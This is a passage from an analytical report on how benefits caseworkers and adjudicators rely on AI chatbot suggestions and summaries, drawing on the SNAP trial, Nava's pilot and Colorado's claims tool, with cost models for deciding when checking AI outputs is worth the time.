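The researchers first built a benchmark of 770 multiple-choice questions. They used federal quality-control data from 2017 to 2022 to find agency staff's common mistakes on SNAP cases, such as misapplied deductions, and had the language model GPT-4 write questions about them. Quality-control auditors from two states revised the questions, and at least two experts confirmed each answer. Each question comes with a card describing the client and has four or five options, one of them correct. One question asks whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. The answer is yes for a client over 60 who receives Social Security, but no for a younger client without a disability.

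Each caseworker answered 45 questions drawn from a pool of 89 in the benchmark. A control group of 31 saw only the questions. The other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question, which appeared gradually as if the chatbot were typing. The researchers had collected the suggestions in advance from two OpenAI models. For each question, they chose the most helpful correct suggestion and the most plausible incorrect one, if the models had produced any.

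This let the researchers set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels, from 53% (21 wrong suggestions out of 45) to 100%. They assigned 51 of the 94 caseworkers to the top three levels. The models are now old, but their age matters less than it would in a test of a single chatbot, because the levels go up to perfect accuracy.

### How much the suggestions helped

Caseworkers without a chatbot got 49% of the questions right, compared with the 20 to 25% expected from guessing. They had about four years' experience on average, but the questions came from errors made by agency staff who have more training on SNAP. Caseworkers with a chatbot averaged 70%.

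| Chatbot accuracy | Caseworkers | Average chatbot accuracy | Caseworker accuracy | Shortfall in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 31 | – | 49% | – |
| 53–73% | 26 | 63% | 57% | 6 |
| 80–93% | 17 | 87% | 73% | 13 |
| 96–100% | 51 | 98% | 76% | 22 |

A caseworker who copied every suggestion would have scored as well as the chatbot, so the last column shows how much accuracy caseworkers lost by answering differently. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". They report that caseworkers begin to lag behind the chatbot when it is around 80% accurate, and that the gap is pronounced above 90%. The gap was widest on hard questions, where caseworkers got only 65% right even when every suggestion was correct.

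The results clearly show a shortfall, but it is unclear whether there is a bend at 80%. Only five to eight caseworkers saw each accuracy level below 96%. A straight line, in which caseworkers gain 0.57 points for each extra point of chatbot accuracy, fits the results slightly better than separate averages for the three bands. The shortfall may therefore grow steadily as chatbots improve, with no bend at 80%.

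The trial imitated a real chatbot from Nava Labs, part of Nava PBC, where one of the paper's authors works. That chatbot got 85% of the study's multiple-choice questions right. Caseworkers using chatbots of roughly that quality scored 73%, so they would have done better by copying the real chatbot's answers. This comparison favours the chatbot, because the researchers had supplied the facts about the client and narrowed the answer to a few options. When they removed the options, the chatbot's accuracy fell to 76%. In an office, someone also has to get the facts from the client and work out which ones matter.

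### What a wrong suggestion does

The models produced usable wrong suggestions for only 35 of the 89 questions, so the fairest comparison is limited to those 35. The table shows the share of questions that caseworkers answered correctly.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4) | 75.0% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium (11) | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
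| Hard (20) | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38.0% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, where it fell by 60% (rounded to two-thirds in the paper's text). Most caseworkers could have answered these questions unaided, but plausible wrong suggestions changed many of their answers.

The exact size of that fall is uncertain for two reasons. Only four questions were easy, and the researchers sorted questions by difficulty after seeing how the control group did. Some questions will have looked easy partly because that group was lucky, which exaggerates the fall. However, three questions that appeared in every version of the test avoid the sorting problem. On those, accuracy fell from 58% without a suggestion to 25% with a wrong one.

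Carelessness doesn't explain the drop in accuracy either. Among caseworkers who passed an attention check, accuracy on easy questions fell even further, from 78.7% to 23.9%.

Wrong suggestions were especially likely to mislead caseworkers on four questions whose answers depended on the client's circumstances, like the one about medical travel. Caseworkers got 33% of these right without a suggestion and 7% with a wrong one. Four questions are too few for a firm estimate, but matching a rule to a person's circumstances is a large part of benefits advice. Changing the client's age or gender when it was irrelevant to the answer made no significant difference.

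Correct AI suggestions helped most on hard questions, where accuracy tripled. Caseworkers therefore benefit most from asking about rules they don't know. The risk is greatest when they ask about a rule they already know.

### Trust that did not follow quality

After the test, the researchers asked caseworkers what share of the chatbots' suggestions had been right. The average estimate was 76%, but the true average across the chatbots they had used was about 86%, so as a group they trusted the chatbots somewhat too little.

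Individual caseworkers' estimates of accuracy were almost unrelated to the actual accuracy of the chatbot they had used. The correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Among those who passed the attention check, it was 0.13, which is still very weak. Their trust therefore had almost no resolution, Lee and See's term for how precisely trust distinguishes levels of a system's capability.

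Gosciak and colleagues found no significant difference in how often caseworkers agreed with good and bad chatbots, or in how often they agreed early and late in the test. Caseworkers who had accepted more earlier suggestions were more likely to accept the next one, so acceptance seems to have been more a personal habit than a judgment about each answer.

Caseworkers could still become more accurate without judging the chatbot well. If they copy roughly the same share of suggestions whatever the quality, a better chatbot gives them more right answers to copy. Even the least accurate chatbot in the trial, at 53%, was slightly more accurate than the average caseworker alone, so copying more suggestions improved accuracy on average. This also explains why caseworkers' scores were about 0.27 points higher for each extra point of accuracy they perceived in their chatbot, even after the researchers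 adjusted for its real accuracy.

The same habit would do harm if a chatbot were less accurate than the staff using it, which might happen in an office that specialises in one benefit. The trial didn't test such a chatbot. So an agency that sees accuracy rise after it introduces a chatbot can't conclude that its caseworkers are catching the chatbot's mistakes.

### Distrust or inability to tell

Gosciak and colleagues believe that caseworkers did worse than the best chatbots because they did not trust the chatbots enough. They also write that caseworkers could not tell when a suggestion was right. Publishing the chatbot's accuracy could reduce distrust, but caseworkers who can't tell right answers from wrong ones would then accept more of both.

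The published figures allow a rough test. Suppose that caseworkers ignore the chatbot on some fixed share of questions, s, answering those as they would have alone, and copy it on the rest without noticing whether it is right. On the 35 questions in the table, they would get 38% right alone. With a right suggestion, their accuracy should be:

(1 − s) + 0.38s = 0.729

This gives s = 0.44. In this model, caseworkers given a wrong suggestion can be right only when they ignore it, so their accuracy should be 0.44 × 0.38, or 17%. Their actual accuracy was 18.5%. The same value of s reproduces the results for easy, medium and hard questions to within four percentage points. It also predicts overall scores of 57%, 70% and 77% for the three bands of chatbot accuracy, close to the actual 57%, 73% and 76%.

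The results therefore fit well with a model in which caseworkers cannot spot wrong suggestions at all. If they had been good at spotting them, they would have kept far more of the answers they would have got right alone. They may still have had a slight ability to spot errors. The fit also doesn't show that each caseworker ignored 44% of the suggestions, since some may have copied nearly all of them and others very few.

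Distrust is also part of the explanation, because caseworkers who trusted a perfect chatbot completely would have scored 100%. But the trust they reported was high enough to justify following the chatbot more often. Someone who would be right 49% of the time alone, and who believes a chatbot is right 76% of the time, should follow it unless they have a good reason to doubt a particular answer. The caseworkers may have overestimated their own knowledge. A caseworker who gets half the questions wrong will disagree with a perfect chatbot on half of them, and may mistake each disagreement for a chatbot error. On hard questions they would disagree more than three-quarters of the time, which is consistent with the larger shortfall on those questions.

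The most likely explanation is that caseworkers doubted the chatbot too often and at the wrong times. Trusting it more would have improved their scores in this trial, but only up to the chatbot's own accuracy, at which point they would have caught none of its errors.

Another trial could separate the two causes by telling a random half of the caseworkers how accurate their chatbot is and asking all of them to estimate their own score. If distrust is the main problem, the informed group should accept more suggestions, both right and wrong. Gosciak and colleagues are testing whether citations to policy documents improve accuracy.

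### What the trial could not measure

The researchers asked participants not to use outside help such as Google or another chatbot, though more than 60% of these caseworkers search Google at least once a day in their normal work. The trial measured whether caseworkers accept an answer without checking it, so its 18.5% doesn't measure how often staff who can open the policy manual would catch a wrong answer. It also doesn't measure exactly how often caseworkers rejected wrong suggestions, because they could reject one and then pick another wrong option.

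Caseworkers took a median of 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without. In a separate comparison in the paper's appendix, the chatbot group was about two seconds slower. Neither difference is statistically significant. Since the suggestions added text to read, caseworkers apparently spent less time on everything else. They didn't have to type a question or rephrase one that the chatbot had misunderstood, so these times are weak evidence of how long they would take with a chatbot in an office.

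The attention check was hard, and 37% of participants failed it. Excluding them barely changes the main result, which becomes 50% without a chatbot and 77% with the best chatbots. Gosciak and colleagues kept these participants in because caseworkers also face competing demands on their attention at work. That's a reasonable choice, although people may lose attention for different reasons in a long online test with no client waiting.

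Participants said that about half the questions resembled situations they met with clients. An official who decides SNAP claims full-time would probably know more of the answers and so have more to judge a suggestion by. But that knowledge may not be enough, given the harm on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer.

### Nava's chatbot in daily use

A live pilot of Nava's chatbot removed many of these restrictions. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes 14 weeks in which 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County could use the chatbot with real clients. They could check its answers because it followed each summary with quotations from official documents and links to the originals, according to Nava PBC's *Building a trustworthy AI chatbot*. The language model chose the documents and paragraphs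 to quote, and ordinary software copied the text. This greatly reduced the risk of invented quotations, though the summary could still be wrong.

Nava's summary reports that caseworkers' accuracy improved by 40% on average. This figure appears to come from the randomised trial and not from live use, where nobody had a set of correct answers. It is a relative figure, since the trial's gain of 21 percentage points on a base of 49% is an improvement of about 44%. The summary doesn't report how often the chatbot was right in the pilot, or how often caseworkers opened a citation.

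Caseworkers' comments to Nava suggest that citations can reassure people who don't open them. One liked that the chatbot "gives you the source of where you're getting the info from". Another, quoted in Nava PBC's *Assistive Chatbot*, was pleased not to have to search for answers outside the chatbot while students waited. Neither remark shows that the caseworker skipped the source, but a visible link gives people a reason to trust an answer before they have read the source. But some users worried about outdated rules, and some of them preferred to check each programme's official website, according to Nava PBC's *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025).

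About 65% of the caseworkers with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week. Use declined over time and varied between sites. Fourteen answers are very little to judge a tool by. If the live chatbot was as accurate as it was on the study's questions, two or three of those answers would be wrong, and a caseworker might notice none of them. The trial's participants had not learned to tell a good chatbot from a bad one even after 45 answers in a row.

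The decline does not show that caseworkers had lost trust. Nava found that some forgot about the tool because they ran benefit checks only once or twice a month. Others felt they already knew the answer, or needed details of local shelters and hotlines that the chatbot didn't have.

Caseworkers who ask only when they don't know the answer are using the chatbot where the trial found the largest gains. But Nava also found that some used it to double-check steps and required documents before advising a client. A wrong chatbot answer could then replace a caseworker's right one, as happened on the trial's easy questions. It is still unknown whether reading the quoted rule prevents this, because the pilot did not compare caseworkers' first answers with their final advice.

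### Adjudicators with the claim on the screen

The Colorado system that drafts questions for unemployment claims gave officials a better chance to check generated text. It showed the claimant's and employer's accounts on the same screen as the draft. In a randomised trial by Magesh and colleagues, eight adjudicators worked on 200 past claims, using the system in alternate weeks. Members of the state's quality-assurance team then compared the sets of questions without knowing who or what had written them.

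The adjudicators used 22% of the system's drafts unchanged, discarded about 1% and edited the rest. The quality reviewers clearly preferred the edited versions to the system's unedited drafts, so the edits were improvements. All eight adjudicators said that editing was important.

Magesh and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of automation bias or algorithm aversion. The claim about automation bias goes further than their data support. They did not plant errors in the drafts or count the errors already there, so the share that adjudicators caught is unknown. Adjudicators could improve a draft's focus and still miss a topic it had left out. Reviewers found no significant difference in average quality between questions written with and without the system, so the adjudicators' editing raised the drafts to roughly the standard of questions they wrote alone.

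The adjudicators were relatively experienced and also worked in good conditions, with closed claims and no backlog. Even when the adjudicators worked without the system, reviewers preferred their questions to the ones the agency had actually sent on the same claims in 56% of comparisons, and preferred the agency's in 26%. People may take more care in a trial than in their ordinary work, which could include reading AI drafts more closely.

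Several differences between the two trials could explain why the Colorado adjudicators handled AI text more successfully. The adjudicators were specialists, they had the source in front of them, and they were editing questions rather than choosing between answers. They could also see whether a question fitted the claim, whereas the SNAP caseworkers had to know a rule that was not on the screen.

A caseworker's confidence that they would notice an AI tool's mistake is weak evidence that they would. Magesh and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which software engineers with AI assistance wrote code with more security flaws and were more confident that it had none.

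## When it is worth re-checking an AI output

The SNAP caseworkers in Los Angeles had to accept or reject each suggestion without looking anything up. In an office, caseworkers can usually open the manual, the claim or the transcript, but each check takes time from another case. Whether a check is worth that time depends on how likely it is to find an error and on how much harm the error would do.

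### The checking rule

A check pays if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

q × d × L > c

Here q is the chance that the output is wrong, and d is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one. L is the harm avoided by finding the error minus the time taken to correct it, and c is the time spent checking, including time wasted on false alarms. Both L and c are measured in minutes.

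Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and finds 80% of errors. If 10% of outputs are wrong, 100 checks take 2,000 minutes and find eight errors on average, or one for every 250 minutes of checking. Checking is therefore worthwhile if the loss from an uncaught error is equivalent to more than 250 minutes of work. If only 2% of outputs are wrong, that threshold rises to 1,250 minutes, or about 21 hours. If spending two minutes reading a cited passage found errors equally well, the thresholds would fall to 25 and 125 minutes.

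When a check has several steps, each step should be worth the time it takes. In the earlier example, tracing the 12 statements in an interview summary took 12 minutes, and reading the 50-page transcript took another 100 minutes. Suppose 5% of summaries contain an error, tracing finds half of those errors, and reading the transcript finds most of the rest, which are omissions.

| Step | Minutes | Errors found | Pays if L exceeds |
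|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the statements | 12 | 50% | 480 minutes |
| Then read the transcript | 100 | a further 45% | 4,444 minutes |
| Both, judged as one check | 112 | 95% | 2,358 minutes |

If L were 3,000 minutes, an official who judged the two steps together would do both, although the reading would take more time than it saved. In asylum cases L is probably much higher. The reading is worthwhile if an average error is worse than losing 74 hours of an official's working time. Many errors don't affect the outcome, so suppose that only one in 20 leads to a wrongful refusal. The reading is then worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is worse than losing about 37 weeks of working time. Few people would deny that sending someone back to persecution is worse than that. The official also has a legal duty to consider all the material facts, whatever the result of the calculation.

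A quick look can help a caseworker decide whether to make a full check. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), a theoretical paper on verifying AI reasoning, shows that the best policy then has two thresholds. It assumes that the full check always gives the right answer. Suppose a full check takes 20 minutes, accepting a wrong draft loses 400 minutes, and discarding a right one loses 100. If the quick look suggests that the draft has less than a 20% chance of being right, the caseworker should discard it. Above 95%, they should accept it, and in between they should make the full check. The upper threshold is the checking rule with d equal to 1, since a 5% chance of losing 400 minutes is an expected loss of 20 minutes, which equals the time the check takes. The policy works only if the quick look gives realistic probabilities, which is difficult for caseworkers who can barely tell right answers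 from wrong ones.

### How long to keep checking

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) asks how long to check an output, as well as whether to check it. In this model, if the output contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Another minute of checking is worthwhile if the chance of finding an error in that minute, multiplied by L, exceeds one minute. The caseworker should therefore stop when the chance that the output still contains an undetected error has fallen to κ / L.

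This stopping point doesn't depend on how accurate the tool is. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, an undetected error costs 600 minutes and a repair costs 10. L is therefore 590, and the stopping point is about 0.85%. The formula then gives these results:

| Outputs wrong before checking | Best checking time | Outputs wrong after checking |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
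| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |

A better tool saves time here, but it doesn't reduce the errors that reach the file until it is good enough to use without checking. Making the output easier to check does reduce those errors, because it lowers κ.

Lijo found that the constant 0.85% drifts under detection curves other than the assumed one. The model also doesn't match reading a transcript from start to finish, because that search ends on the last page. The general pattern is more robust. A caseworker who checks until further effort isn't worthwhile will check a better tool less, and so gives up part of the gain in accuracy to save time.

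Misjudging a tool's error rate wastes time, especially when the caseworker underestimates it. Suppose 10% of outputs are wrong but the caseworker believes that only 1% are. They check each output for less than a minute instead of 12, and 8.5% of outputs go into files with an error. This saves about 12 minutes of checking per output, but the misjudgment loses 33.5 minutes per output once the time later lost to the errors is included. Overestimating the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes. A caseworker who is unsure how good a tool is should therefore err towards checking.

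Lijo tested how AI reviewers decide whether to check drafts containing nine financial figures. Their instructions counted each lookup as three minutes lost and an error that got through as ten hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. When the instructions correctly gave the error rate as 2%, three-quarters of the reviewers checked nothing. When they correctly gave it as 10% or more, all the reviewers checked everything. When the instructions gave 3% but the true rate was 30%, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when the instructions gave the true rate. All of these errors got through because the reviewer hadn't looked up a line that would have exposed them. The reviewers were programs applying the time values in their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave.

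### Rare errors

When a tool's error rate falls from 10% to 2%, skipping a check becomes more reasonable in any one case, because the check is five times less likely to find an error. The remaining errors may also be harder to catch. People tend to miss a larger share of what they are searching for when it is rare, an effect Wolfe and colleagues described in 2005. At a 2% error rate, if the share of errors that a 20-minute check catches falls from 80% to 50%, the loss an error must cause for the check to be worth doing rises from 1,250 minutes to 2,000.

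The remaining errors may also be harder to recognise. *In Search of Verifiability* describes AI advice that is wrong for a credible reason, so explaining the advice doesn't expose the mistake. Developers can most easily find and fix obvious faults, such as garbled names. Errors that read naturally, such as a real rule applied to the wrong kind of claimant, therefore probably make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

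The new tool still leaves fewer errors in the files when caseworkers check every output. In 100 outputs, the old tool makes ten errors and the caseworker misses two, while the new tool makes two and the caseworker misses one. The danger is that staff stop checking the new tool's outputs. Both of its errors would then stay in the files, as many as with the old tool and full checking.

Caseworkers get little feedback that would warn them of this. Suppose an official handles ten outputs a week, 2% of which are wrong. She checks one in five at random, and a check has an 80% chance of catching an error (d = 0.8). She would find an error about once every 31 weeks. After six months without finding one, she could easily conclude that the tool doesn't make mistakes.

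In laboratory studies, people who watch a display for rare events usually get worse the longer they watch, but *Vigilance Impossible* (2015) found no such decline in airline pilots doing routine monitoring in the cockpit. The pilots missed things after other tasks interrupted them, and they reported that their minds often wandered when they were not interrupted. Caseworkers' working conditions are more like those of pilots than those of laboratory participants, so interruptions by phone calls and urgent cases may be a bigger problem than long hours of reviewing.

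### Workload and what counts as complacency

An official who checks one summary in five and misses an error in another is not necessarily complacent. Nobody can watch several instruments at once, so researchers who study this kind of monitoring use the idea of optimal sampling, which means looking at each instrument as often as the risk of trouble and the consequences of missing it justify. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that even someone who does this will miss signals, and that people are complacent only if they look less often than the best strategy requires. In a passage quoted in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation safety firm Aerossurance, they object that calling behaviour complacent means "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals".

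*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* models the best sampling strategy in a flight simulation and applies the model to data from earlier research. Participants with constant, highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but became more efficient over time. The researchers argue that this doesn't fit complacency, which should have made monitoring worse as people grew used to the automation.

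The same reasoning applies when a caseworker has a fixed amount of time for checking. Suppose she receives 40 outputs a week, 5% of them wrong, and has 180 minutes to check them. At 20 minutes each, she can check nine. If she picks them at random and finds 80% of the errors in them, she catches about one error every three weeks, out of about six, even if she checks carefully. Even if all 40 outputs are worth checking under the rule, she has to choose those with the highest expected saving per minute. If nine checks are too few, only the agency can give her more time.

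A heavy workload also makes each check less worthwhile. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review linked complacency to doing several tasks at once. A heavy workload can also raise c in the checking rule, because 20 minutes of checking may displace work worth 40 minutes, and a tired reader may find only 40% of errors. At an error rate of 10%, these two changes raise the smallest loss that justifies a check from 250 minutes to 1,000. Skipping the check may then be the best use of the official's time, although a lighter workload would serve the public better.

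### Whose loss counts

The rule's result depends on whose loss goes into L. Suppose a benefits tool is wrong 5% of the time, a 20-minute check finds 80% of the errors, and an undetected error leads to a wrongful refusal. The claimant loses income and spends months on an appeal, which we treat as equivalent to losing 6,000 minutes for illustration. The agency spends an average of 600 minutes correcting the refusal. The caseworker loses an hour if the case comes back to them, which happens one time in ten, so their average loss is six minutes.

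| Whose loss | L in minutes | Expected saving from one check |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | 6,000 | 240 minutes |
| Agency | 600 | 24 minutes |
| Caseworker | 6 | 0.24 minutes |
| All three | 6,606 | 264 minutes |

The check takes the caseworker 20 minutes and saves them about 15 seconds, so a caseworker who considered only their own time would skip it. It is barely worthwhile for the agency but plainly worthwhile for everyone combined. If the check took an hour, an agency that counted only its own costs would skip it too.

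*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this kind of conflict mathematically. In the model, a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result, weighing success against effort. The institution gains more from success than the worker does and bears less of the effort. The worker can therefore check less than the institution would want, even if they know exactly how accurate the AI is and have no automation bias, so correcting a caseworker's beliefs about a tool would not solve this problem.

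In the model, a worker can do the task by hand, accept the AI's work unchecked, or check it, and a slight difference in checking skill can change which option they choose. In the main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time alone and the AI 65%. A worker who is poor at spotting errors may still hand the task over to save effort, which leaves the institution with a 65% success rate. If the AI improves to 70%, handing over becomes attractive to more workers. Results improve for those who had already switched, but get worse for those who switch now and don't check.

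Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with data from a clinician who read chest X-rays. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases completely right alone and 15 with help from an AI that got 14 right by itself, and took about a third less time with the AI. Differences of one or two cases could easily be chance, so the example shows how to apply the model but is not evidence for it. The model also leaves out the claimant, so a public agency using it would have to count harm to people outside the agency as part of the institution's loss.

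Fear of blame can make caseworkers check too much for some errors and too little for others. A wrong name in a decision letter is easy to trace to the official who signed it, so a cautious official may check names repeatedly. A missing account of detention is less likely to be noticed, so the same official has little personal reason to look for it, even though the omission could do far more damage.

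Making people answer for their accuracy brings their interests closer to the public's, but experiments on how well this works have had mixed results. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Two years earlier, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had reported in *Automation Bias* that imposing accountability on airline pilots in simulated flights made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Professional pilots probably also feel responsible without an experimenter's prompting, which leaves less room for improvement. Accountability can do harm when officials answer mainly for the number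 of decisions they make, as production targets encourage, because this gives them a reason to check less.

### Making the check cheaper

People check more when checking is easier. By the early 2020s, many experiments had found that explaining an AI's advice did not stop people from following it when it was wrong. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the explanations had saved people too little effort. In their experiments, explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard to do without them. Overreliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand (a higher c in the checking rule) and fell when the bonus for getting the task right was larger (a higher L). Participants also gave up money to use an AI whose explanations were easier to understand. The researchers conclude that overreliance is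 partly a strategic choice.

Finding a route through a maze, one of the tasks used in this research, is slow, but checking a route that the AI has drawn is quick. *In Search of Verifiability* argues more generally that explanations help only if they let a person check the AI's answer. It lists 29 tests of explanations from earlier studies. In five of these, the explanations allowed checking, and in all five, people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. People with the AI also did better than both in three other tests, but there the AI's recommendation and confidence score had been enough without any explanation. In the remaining 21, people with the AI did not outperform both. The pattern is striking, but the researchers who proposed the theory also decided which explanations allowed checking.

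Later experiments with newer models suggest that more explanation often doesn't help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, described earlier, people recovered from fewer wrong predictions when they saw a language model's explanation than when they saw a plain probability. A fluent argument makes an answer more convincing without making it easier to check.

A casework tool should therefore show the evidence that settles the question. If an adjudicator asks for the current benefit rate, the quoted line from the official table settles it in seconds. If a tool labels an applicant's account inconsistent and highlights the phrases that influenced the label, the official still has to decide whether the account is inconsistent. Sometimes evidence can confirm an answer but not rule it out. In the maze, a route that runs through a wall is wrong, but another route may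 exist. Similarly, if a citation doesn't support an answer, the caseworker needs a better source, but the answer may still be right. The caseworker must also know enough to recognise the right evidence, and many of the SNAP caseworkers did not.

People may skip a check even when it takes very little effort. In the flight simulation that Skitka reported, the accurate gauges were on the same screen as the faulty aid, but 23.1% of participants with the aid followed all six of its wrong instructions. Looking at a gauge took their attention away from the target they had to track. They were also students fulfilling a course requirement, so a mistake had almost no consequences for them.

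### Cues that prompt a check

Caseworkers who can't check everything need some sign of which outputs are likely to be wrong. Possible cues for re-checking include a conflict with what they remember from the interview, a missing reference, an unusual case and high stakes. There is little direct evidence on how caseworkers choose which outputs to check, and even less on whether they choose the ones that are wrong. The child-protection teams in Douglas County questioned scores that contradicted their own decisions, and some users of Nava's chatbot went to official websites because they worried about outdated rules.

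Some people may not look for cues. Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, surveyed 63 people who had briefly tried an AI system for reviewing research literature. The system made users approve each stage, but 22 of them said they would trust its summaries and reports without further checking. The respondents were not caseworkers and only said what they would do, but the result suggests that an approval step does not by itself make people check more carefully.

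A conflict between an AI summary and the caseworker's memory is a better reason to re-check the summary when the caseworker knows the case well. Suppose 5% of summaries are wrong. An official who conducted the interview notices a conflict in 80% of the wrong summaries and mistakenly sees one in 5% of the correct ones. A colleague who has only skimmed the file notices a conflict in 20% of the wrong summaries and mistakenly sees one in 15% of the correct ones.

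| Official | Chance of error if they notice a conflict | Chance of error if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Conducted the interview | 46% | 1.1% |
| Skimmed the file | 6.6% | 4.7% |

For the interviewer, a 20-minute check that finds 80% of errors is worth doing if an uncaught error would lose at least 55 minutes when the tool and the interviewer disagree, or about 2,300 minutes when they don't. For the colleague, the thresholds are about 380 minutes with a disagreement and 530 without, so a disagreement should hardly affect the decision to check, even though the colleague might feel just as sure that something is wrong. There is also no disagreement to notice when the tool and the caseworker make the same mistake.

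*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested signals such as missing references and stated confidence on financial documents, using four AI models and six tasks, including extracting fund terms and summarising public filings. In one version, the tool had to cite a passage and state its confidence for each item. Reviewers could then start with the least confident items and stop when they expected no more than 1% of items to remain wrong. On average, they would have to review 49% of items, and the error limit held in 17 of 20 tests. Without stated confidence, they would have to review every item, but only because the method assumed they had nothing else to guide them.

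The halving probably doesn't carry over to interview summaries. Ahuja measured how often a tool's confidence was higher for a correct item than for an incorrect one. For summaries, the result was 52%, where chance is 50%, so a caseworker who skipped the high-confidence statements would be choosing which ones to check almost at random.

A missing reference is a better reason to check a statement than low confidence, because the caseworker has no quick way to confirm the statement, though it may still be true. About 7% of the passages cited in Ahuja's summaries did not occur in the source. Before a correction to the method, faults in converting the documents caused a fifth of the apparent citation failures, so the source may contain a passage even when the link to it is broken. A real passage may also not support the statement attached to it, and checking references won't reveal facts that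 the summary left out.

**Unusual cases and difficult tasks.** *In Search of Verifiability* compares this cue to the way experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow, where it fails, though it usually works elsewhere. A caseworker can do the same only if someone has found out which kinds of cases the tool gets wrong. A case that is unusual for the caseworker may be easy for the software, and an ordinary one may need a calculation that the software often gets wrong.

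The kind of task is probably the best-supported cue for when to re-check an output. In Ahuja's tests, accuracy was 100% for copying defined fields from a document, 89% for applying a legal classification and 80% for checking whether accounts added up. Those documents were cleaner than most case files and the figures will differ elsewhere, but an agency can measure its own tool's accuracy on each kind of task. It might find, for instance, that income calculations need far more checks than dates of birth.

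Past mistakes can also prompt people to check. Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria for *Alignment Debt*. Of those who reported problems such as unreliable or locally irrelevant answers, 91.5% said they verified outputs, compared with 80.8% of those who reported none. The causation could run the other way, since people who check more find more errors. Either way, a caseworker whose tool rarely makes visible mistakes gets few such prompts to check.

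**Stakes.** High stakes are a good reason to check an output because they raise L, even though they aren't evidence that the output is wrong. If a wrongful refusal would do more harm than a wrongful grant, a summary that supports a refusal deserves a closer look than one that supports a grant, even if both are equally accurate.

Good cues can help officials catch more errors in the same checking time. The official who could check nine of 40 outputs a week caught 0.36 errors on average by choosing at random. If a cue picked out nine outputs of which 15% were wrong, she would catch 1.08, three times as many. About 2% of the other 31 would still be wrong, but she could not learn that rate by checking only the outputs with a cue.

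Someone therefore has to check a random sample of the outputs that raise no suspicion. If checking is worthwhile only when at least 2% of outputs are wrong, an agency needs about 150 consecutive outputs without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 2%. For the 0.85% threshold in Lijo's example, it needs 352. The count applies only to the kind of output and version of the tool that were sampled, so it has to start again when the supplier changes the model.

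## Whether checking uses up the time saved

Even if each check is worth the time it takes, the checks together can take longer than the old way of working. An agency that buys a tool therefore needs to work out the net time saved across all its cases.

### Net time saved

For an average case:

net time saved = T − (U + vR + C + H)

T is the time the task took before the tool, and U is the time spent using the tool. The caseworker re-reads the source in full in a share v of cases, and each re-reading takes R minutes. C is the expected time spent on corrections. H is each case's share of the overhead from training, specialist review and audits.

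Suppose an official used to spend 70 minutes reading an interview transcript and noting the main facts. Reading the AI summary takes 10 minutes, and re-reading the transcript to check it takes 60. Corrections average 2 minutes a case, and overhead averages 3. If the official re-reads the transcript in a share v of cases, the average saving per case is 70 − (10 + 60v + 2 + 3), or 55 − 60v minutes.

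| Share of cases fully re-read | Net minutes saved per case |
|---|---|
| None | 55 |
| A quarter | 40 |
| Half | 25 |
| About 92% | 0 |
| All | −5 |

At one half, the saving is close to 23 minutes, the smaller of the two figures the Home Office reported for its asylum tools. The larger was 37 minutes.

Full re-reading loses time because most of the old task was reading. An official who still reads everything saves at most the ten minutes of note-making, and then spends ten minutes reading the summary. A more accurate tool would hardly help. Even if it made no errors and C fell to zero, full re-reading would still lose three minutes a case.

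The calculation is different for a tool that replaces writing. Suppose a social worker used to spend 45 minutes writing up an hour-long visit, and software now drafts the note. Operating the software takes 5 minutes, checking the draft against memory takes 10, and corrections and overhead take 3 each, so the social worker saves 24 minutes. If they checked the draft by listening to the whole recording instead, they would lose 26 minutes. Whether a note-taking tool saves time therefore depends heavily on how its users check the drafts.

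### Note-taking in social work

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that text-based work takes up at least 68% of social workers' time. Keir Starmer claimed as prime minister that AI could "almost halve" their paperwork, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transcribing trust*. If he meant all text-based work, then by his claim the tools would free about a third of their time.

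The institute, an independent research body, interviewed 39 people about the tools in 2025. They worked in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland, according to a summary by the social care organisation CASCAIDr (2026). Many said the tools freed up time, but these savings are self-reported. In *Scribe and prejudice*, written for the institute, Parker (2026) reports that some spent a few minutes checking an output and others spent hours. In the example above, a few minutes of checking would leave most of the saving, but an hour would take longer than the tool had saved.

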